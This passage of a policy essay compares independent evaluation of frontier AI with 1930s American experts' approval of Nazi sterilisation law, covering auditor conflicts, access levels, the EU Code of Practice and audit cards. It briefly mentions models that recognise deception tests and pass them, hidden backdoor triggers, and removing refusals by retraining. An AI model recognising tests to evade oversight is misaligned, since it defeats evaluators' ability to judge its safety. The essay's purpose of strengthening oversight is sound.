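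In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended a stricter rule, with cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Their co-authors include people from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so the case for such a rule was already familiar inside the organisations it would affect. Banning recent developer employees from evaluations would deprive these organisations of some of the people best able to do the work.

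**Family and friends.** The main part of rule 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", but the more specific provisions cover a narrow group of relatives. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example in which a brother and sister found an AI company together. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific prompt in the checklist would reveal this conflict.

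An honest evaluator would surely disclose the sister and the job offer under the general rule. But a checklist is most useful for people who would rather not think about their conflicts, and it matters that the questions are specific because these people are the most likely to answer only what the form asks.

**Donors' stakes.** In the same story, the siblings' father invests in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets donors leave such stakes undisclosed. This is probably the most important gap for the Forum's members, because so much of their money comes from a few philanthropic sources. It would also be the easiest to close, at least for large donors. An evaluator could ask anyone who gives more than a set amount whether they own shares in a leading developer, and publish the answer.

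Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. No standard for evaluators could do so alone, because developers control the invitations.

Bak-Coleman published these criticisms on 3 December 2026, so by 5 December the Forum had had only two days to answer them. Its letter had already described AEF-1 as one example of terms that need to be standardised and enforced, and said that "far more work" was necessary. The standard is still much better than nothing. In 1933, readers of Eugenical News would have learned of Laughlin's stake in the standard being applied if the reviewer had had to answer a single question about it.

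### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a regulator removes such a conflict. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

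The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 factories. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the others under the old system. Under the new rules, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then went back to some factories and measured the pollution again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

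Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just under the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors chose numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met a standard when it did not. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

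Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives, and that replacing bad auditors with good ones would have helped less. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much random assignment, central payment and rechecking each contributed.

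Most AI developers still choose and pay their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did at first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with it. Compulsory audits are an improvement on voluntary promises, but if each developer chooses and pays its auditor, Illinois will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. It adds that an assessor may rely too heavily on regular contracts from one company,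 hold shares in it or receive bonuses linked to its performance.

### Why the remedy would not have worked on eugenicists

Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution correctly but had a financial reason to report false readings. When that reason was removed, they mostly reported the truth. The same change would probably not have corrected Popenoe and Kopp, because they already believed what they wrote about the Nazi sterilisation law.

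If a neutral body in 1934 had drawn names from a pool of recognised eugenics experts and paid them a fixed fee to judge the German law, Laughlin might have lost the job to Popenoe, Leon Whitney or Clarence Campbell. None of them needed German money to approve of the law, so the fixed fee would have changed nothing. A second eugenicist sent to recheck the work would probably have read the same files and accepted the same diagnoses, a weakness that Germany's appeal courts shared.

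Rechecking worked in Gujarat because an engineer could put an instrument in a chimney and get a reading that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the factory. No such instrument existed for hereditary feeblemindedness, and none exists yet for some AI risks. If two evaluators use the same test to decide whether a model is deceptive, and the model has learned to recognise that test, they will agree and may both be wrong. A second team can more easily check whether a safeguard blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, or whether a company kept a record it says it kept. Random assignment and central payment would be most useful for checks like these.

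Random assignment also needs a large supply of qualified auditors. Only a handful of groups can now examine an unreleased model from the inside, and many of them share funders and former colleagues. Choosing among them at random would stop a developer from picking its favourite, but it would not bring in anyone with a different outlook.

Shared belief needs a different remedy, which is to include people who do not share it. The American Neurological Association's committee reached more sceptical conclusions about sterilisation than the eugenicists had because it examined the evidence on heredity that they took for granted. The Forum's letter moves in this direction by asking developers to take in several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them disagree publicly. For AI, this could mean including a specialist in discrimination who thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated, or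 a researcher who thinks companies should not be building such systems at all. Both would be less comfortable colleagues, and a developer free to choose would probably not invite either of them.

### Government testers

Governments can remove the payment problem by employing the evaluators. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, so neither depends on fees from developers or donations from their employees.

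Government AI safety institutes usually have less power than people expect of a government inspector. In an interview with Lawfare, Christina Knight describes an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office that is not necessarily a regulator. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the British institute as saying that its tests are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Where developers cooperate voluntarily, a government tester has to worry about future access, much as METR does. A publicly paid tester with no right of entry is in a weaker position than Gujarat's auditors were after the reform, because factories there had to accept whoever the regulator sent.

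Government bodies can help develop shared methods that let one team rerun another's test and catch its mistakes. AISI, the British institute, reports that an international network of such bodies has completed its first guidance on best practice, which should make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

Evaluators on a public salary also face political pressure. The British and American governments both want AI companies to invest and succeed. In 2025 each removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. A minister who can rename an institute can also tell it what to study. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. One official said of AI companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Staff working for such a government may hesitate to publish a finding that seems to support regulation. Like them, the doctors on Germany's Hereditary Health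 Courts did not depend on those they judged for their positions, but they served a state that wanted sterilisations.

Private evaluators can also receive government money, and official bodies can have ties to private donors. METR, which the British institute helps to fund, also has a contract to advise the European AI Office. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on an AI panel after a Byline Times investigation. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

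## Access and the question put to the expert

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still give a misleading verdict if they see too little or answer too narrow a question. More access does not make up for a question that is too narrow. Marie Kopp, for example, saw far more of the German sterilisation programme than the Eugenical News reviewer did and approved of it just as firmly.

### What an AI evaluator may see

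Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. They may also get a version without its usual safeguards. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let evaluators retrain the model on their own data. "White-box" access lets evaluators see and alter all of the model's internal computations.

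Deeper access can reveal abilities that do not show up in a model's answers. A model that does not explain how to make a poison when asked may be unable to, or it may have been trained to refuse. An evaluator who can retrain the model can try to remove the refusal and ask again.

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. The lowest pairs black-box access with basic information, the middle pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest pairs white-box access with nearly everything the developer knows. All three assume at least 20 working days. In 2025 Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer the middle level safely. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model,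 but they had only public information.

Plenty of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave can be very hard to find from the model's answers, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. An evaluator with only a week can make little use of thousands of internal documents.

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental leaks and access that outlasts the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with existing precautions, such as keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface.

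### The European Union's terms

The EU has tried to set minimum terms for this work in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can choose to follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

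The Code's section on external evaluation, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover between 5 and 15 companies. A developer that signs must have qualified outsiders test a new model for each serious risk. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation.

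A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer that uses the second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could matter a good deal, because the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, warns in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

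The Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information, computing power and time. It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

Under the Code's terms for testing after release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow its rules for disclosing faults. Those rules may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. Because these protections cover testing after release, they may not help the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who often study unreleased models.

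The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must describe what access evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The public may still see very little of the report, but at least one government body should see the developer's full case.

### How much assurance the access supports

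Readers also need to know how far they can trust an evaluator's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues try to express this degree of trust in their four AI Assurance Levels.

A level-one audit, which relies heavily on what the company says, takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. It can detect dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment.

Level two takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check that they are examining the model customers use, and interview staff in several departments. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic had some features of this level, although METR was investigating one question rather than the whole company.

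At level three, auditors stay for years and may look into anything. At level four, they assume that the company is trying to cheat, as arms inspectors might assume that a country is cheating on a treaty.

The Americans who judged the German law fit only roughly on these scales.

| What the reviewer had | Who had it | Nearest AI equivalent | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute, press reports and scientific journals | The 1933 reviewer and Popenoe | Reading a developer's published safety policy | How officials used the law |
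| An arranged visit | Peter and Stoddard | A demonstration by the developer's staff | Whatever the hosts did not show |
| Case files and interviews | Kopp | Internal documents and staff interviews, as at level two | Wrong diagnoses in the files |

None of them had anything like black-box access, which would have meant giving the Hereditary Health Courts test cases, for example by sending several courts the same anonymous file to see whether they agreed. Eliot Slater came closest by comparing published appeals. In *Appeals Against Sterilization*, he noted "a certain lack of uniformity between court and court".

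Even Slater seems to have misread the public figures, taking the 56,000 sterilisation orders of 1934 for completed operations. According to the University of Oregon summary, surgeons that year performed only slightly more than half as many operations as the courts ordered.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges a whole organisation after examining only one part of it. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier model internally. Lothrop Stoddard made this kind of error when he judged Germany's courts after watching four appeals in Berlin.

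### Why case files did not help Kopp

Kopp had broad access to officials and records, and more time than many AI evaluators get. But there is no sign that she did the independent checking that makes a level-two audit worth having.

She also seems to have settled the most important question, whether the state should be sterilising these people, before she opened the files. In the passage that German History in Documents and Images reprints, she began by calling the sterilisation law "accepted as beneficial legislation", intended to ease the difficulties of "the afflicted". She did not say who had accepted it, and in 1934 there were appeals against more than 8,000 sterilisation orders. Kopp then considered whether officials discriminated by class, race or religion. Reading twice as many files might have helped her answer that better, but it would not have led her to question the law itself.

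The officials she met were unlikely to suggest it either. Slater explained in *German Eugenics in Practice* that the Catholic Church forbade Catholic public health physicians to order sterilisations, while the state compelled them to. In districts with two public health physicians, a Catholic sometimes handed all this work to the other. Where this happened, a foreigner who asked to meet the doctor in charge of sterilisation would meet the one who had no religious objection to it.

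### Judging the procedure and judging the aim

A reviewer can judge a law's procedure by asking whether the text is clear and whether the courts follow it and correct their mistakes. Judging the law's aim requires asking whether the state should pursue that aim at all. The 1933 reviewer praised the drafting, Popenoe praised the specialists behind it, and Kopp praised the courts. All three took for granted that the state should prevent people it considered defective from having children.

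Slater's work shows how far someone can criticise the procedure without rejecting the aim. He still thought it right to sterilise the woman whose diagnosis he doubted, but wrote that "it is poor law to do the right thing on the wrong grounds." He saw the larger issue too, and wrote of Germans being "selected and bred like a herd of cattle" in *The City as Godparent*, the closing section of his 1936 article. But he spent most of the article on how the law worked.

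The use of courts encouraged outsiders to concentrate on procedure. An essay from the Mauthausen Memorial argues that forced sterilisation looked objective partly because the state had given the decision to courts, where judges and doctors examined each case. A conscientious visitor could easily spend six months studying the hearings and appeals.

The aim also depended on factual claims, some of which were in doubt before the law passed. Psychologist Henry Goddard's 1912 study of a family he called the Kallikaks had helped persuade people that feeblemindedness was hereditary. According to Kuhl, Goddard had distanced himself from the study by 1928. Even so, a new German edition came out in November 1933, and its translator presented the sterilisation law as a result of the questions Goddard had raised.

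According to Slater, Germans who objected to compulsion cited another finding, that practically all the children of people with schizophrenia were born before the parent became ill. If this was correct, sterilising people after a diagnosis would prevent very few births. A reviewer could have looked into either point without taking a position on compulsion.

### Testing developers against their own thresholds

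AI evaluators can be in a similar position when they check a developer against a standard the developer wrote. METR, for instance, examined whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

Under the Code of Practice, outsiders test the model, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why their limits are acceptable, leave a safety margin and hold back any model that fails.

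Suppose a developer decides to hold back a model only if it can guide an untrained person through every step of making a biological weapon. An evaluator finds that it can help with most of the steps but not all, and truthfully reports that the model is below the threshold. Many people would think the threshold was far too high, and the report would give them no reason to change their minds.

According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming that the developer's tests were sound, checking its claims by independent methods, and adding to its testing capacity. None of these involves asking whether the developer chose the right limit.

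So AI evaluators often take a developer's aims and limits for granted, but less completely than the American eugenicists took sterilisation for granted. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria, and to judge companies against the law and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the developer's reasons for its limits, so a public authority can at least challenge them. METR has also shown that it will reject a developer's argument, as it did with Anthropic's in May.

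Having evaluators settle these questions themselves would not necessarily be better, because people who are good at testing models have no special authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. But evaluators can make clear that they have not settled these questions, and readers should not take "below the threshold" to mean "safe".

### Is a capability easier to judge than a law?

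Evaluators have a good reply to this comparison. They can test whether a model can break into a particular computer, but no experiment can show whether a law is just. On this view, an evaluator who sticks to measurement gives the public reliable information, and others can argue about what to do with it.

The reply is most convincing when the model succeeds. If it writes a program that breaks into the computer, the evaluator can run the program, and so can someone who distrusts the evaluator. Failure is harder to interpret, because better instructions or more time might have brought out the ability. This is one of the main reasons Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have deeper access.

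It can also be hard to tell whether some thresholds have been crossed. METR's plausible range for the acceleration of Anthropic's progress ran from well below the company's apparent threshold to well above it, so the answer depended a lot on judgement.

Someone also has to make value judgements before the test begins, about which dangers to measure and how many failures are too many. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Audit Cards* that the standards for AI evaluations are "inherently based on subjective human values". The reply therefore works for the question "Can the model do this?" but much less well for "Is it safe enough to release?"

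### Other differences from the 1930s

The German state could have police take a person to hospital to be sterilised by force. No AI developer has that power, and people can usually refuse to use AI products. But they cannot opt out of the effects of a cyberattack that a model made possible, so the public has not fully consented to the risks. Even so, an evaluator who wrongly approves a model is not helping to justify a programme of forced surgery.

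The people the courts ordered sterilised had names and files, and visitors could have asked to speak to some of them. Bostroem, the German author who supplied Slater's appeal cases, wrote that everyone was entitled to be heard and that a doctor must arrange representation for patients who could not act for themselves. Since Bostroem recognised this while supporting the law, Kopp could have recognised it too.

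AI evaluators often study harms that have not happened yet, so they have no victims to interview. The American visitors had an easier task in this respect. Evaluators have less excuse for not interviewing people whom AI has already affected, such as job applicants rejected by software.

AI tests are much easier to repeat than court cases. An evaluator can give a model the same task a thousand times, then change one word and repeat the test, usually without hurting anyone. Rival evaluators also do this work and may reach different conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and several private groups do similar work. The American eugenicists, by contrast, mostly belonged to the same few societies and cited one another.

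Critics of AI companies can also publish freely in the countries where many of the leading developers are based. Slater wrote that in Germany law or force controlled what people could say, "even in the scientific world". But America had a free press in 1933, and the eugenicists dismissed the serious objections to the law that its newspapers printed.

Eugenical News did act on one complaint, from the Nazi monthly Volk und Rasse, which objected in 1936 that the journal had overstated the number of forced sterilisations. Kuhl reports that the next issue of Eugenical News carried a correction and an apology.

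### What an audit card would disclose

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish an "audit card" with their results, either as a separate document or as part of the main report. The card would cover who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

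Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only 7 specified what access and resources the auditors had. Only 3 gave details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details were mostly about people recruited for comparison with the model. No report explained what changes would make its findings out of date. They also examined 21 laws, policies and other frameworks, only 2 of which called for auditors to report their access and resources.

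Some evaluators now disclose much more. METR's November report on Anthropic described the staff time involved, the kinds of evidence used and the effect of the redactions. These details would fill much of a card.

A card for the 1933 review would have had to disclose Laughlin's stake in the verdict and how little the reviewer had seen. Kopp's would have had to disclose how many files she read and who helped her get permission to read them. Both cards would also have had to include the assumptions that the conditions listed in the law were hereditary and that the state was entitled to sterilise people who had them. Readers could then have seen what the favourable verdicts left untested.

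People can easily overlook an assumption that all their colleagues share, so a card might not have led either of them to disclose it. Staufer and colleagues also concede that auditors' disclosures would be difficult to verify.

### How often does outside approval mislead?

Historians have studied American praise for the 1933 law because the law proved disastrous. They have much less reason to write about foreign experts who correctly approved a sensible vaccination law. A collection of failures can show how experts went wrong, but not how often they do. An AI evaluator who resembled Kopp in several ways might still be correct, and Kopp's case provides no basis for estimating how likely that is.

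To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to select approvals without knowing the outcomes, and then check them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat came much closer to this, because engineers could compare the auditors' readings with their own. But its results may not carry over from auditors measuring smoke and waste water to people judging whether a model is deceptive.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI. Staufer and colleagues scored how much the 20 reports disclosed, but not whether their conclusions were correct. Such a count would take time, because many reassuring findings concern disasters that might not happen for years, if at all.
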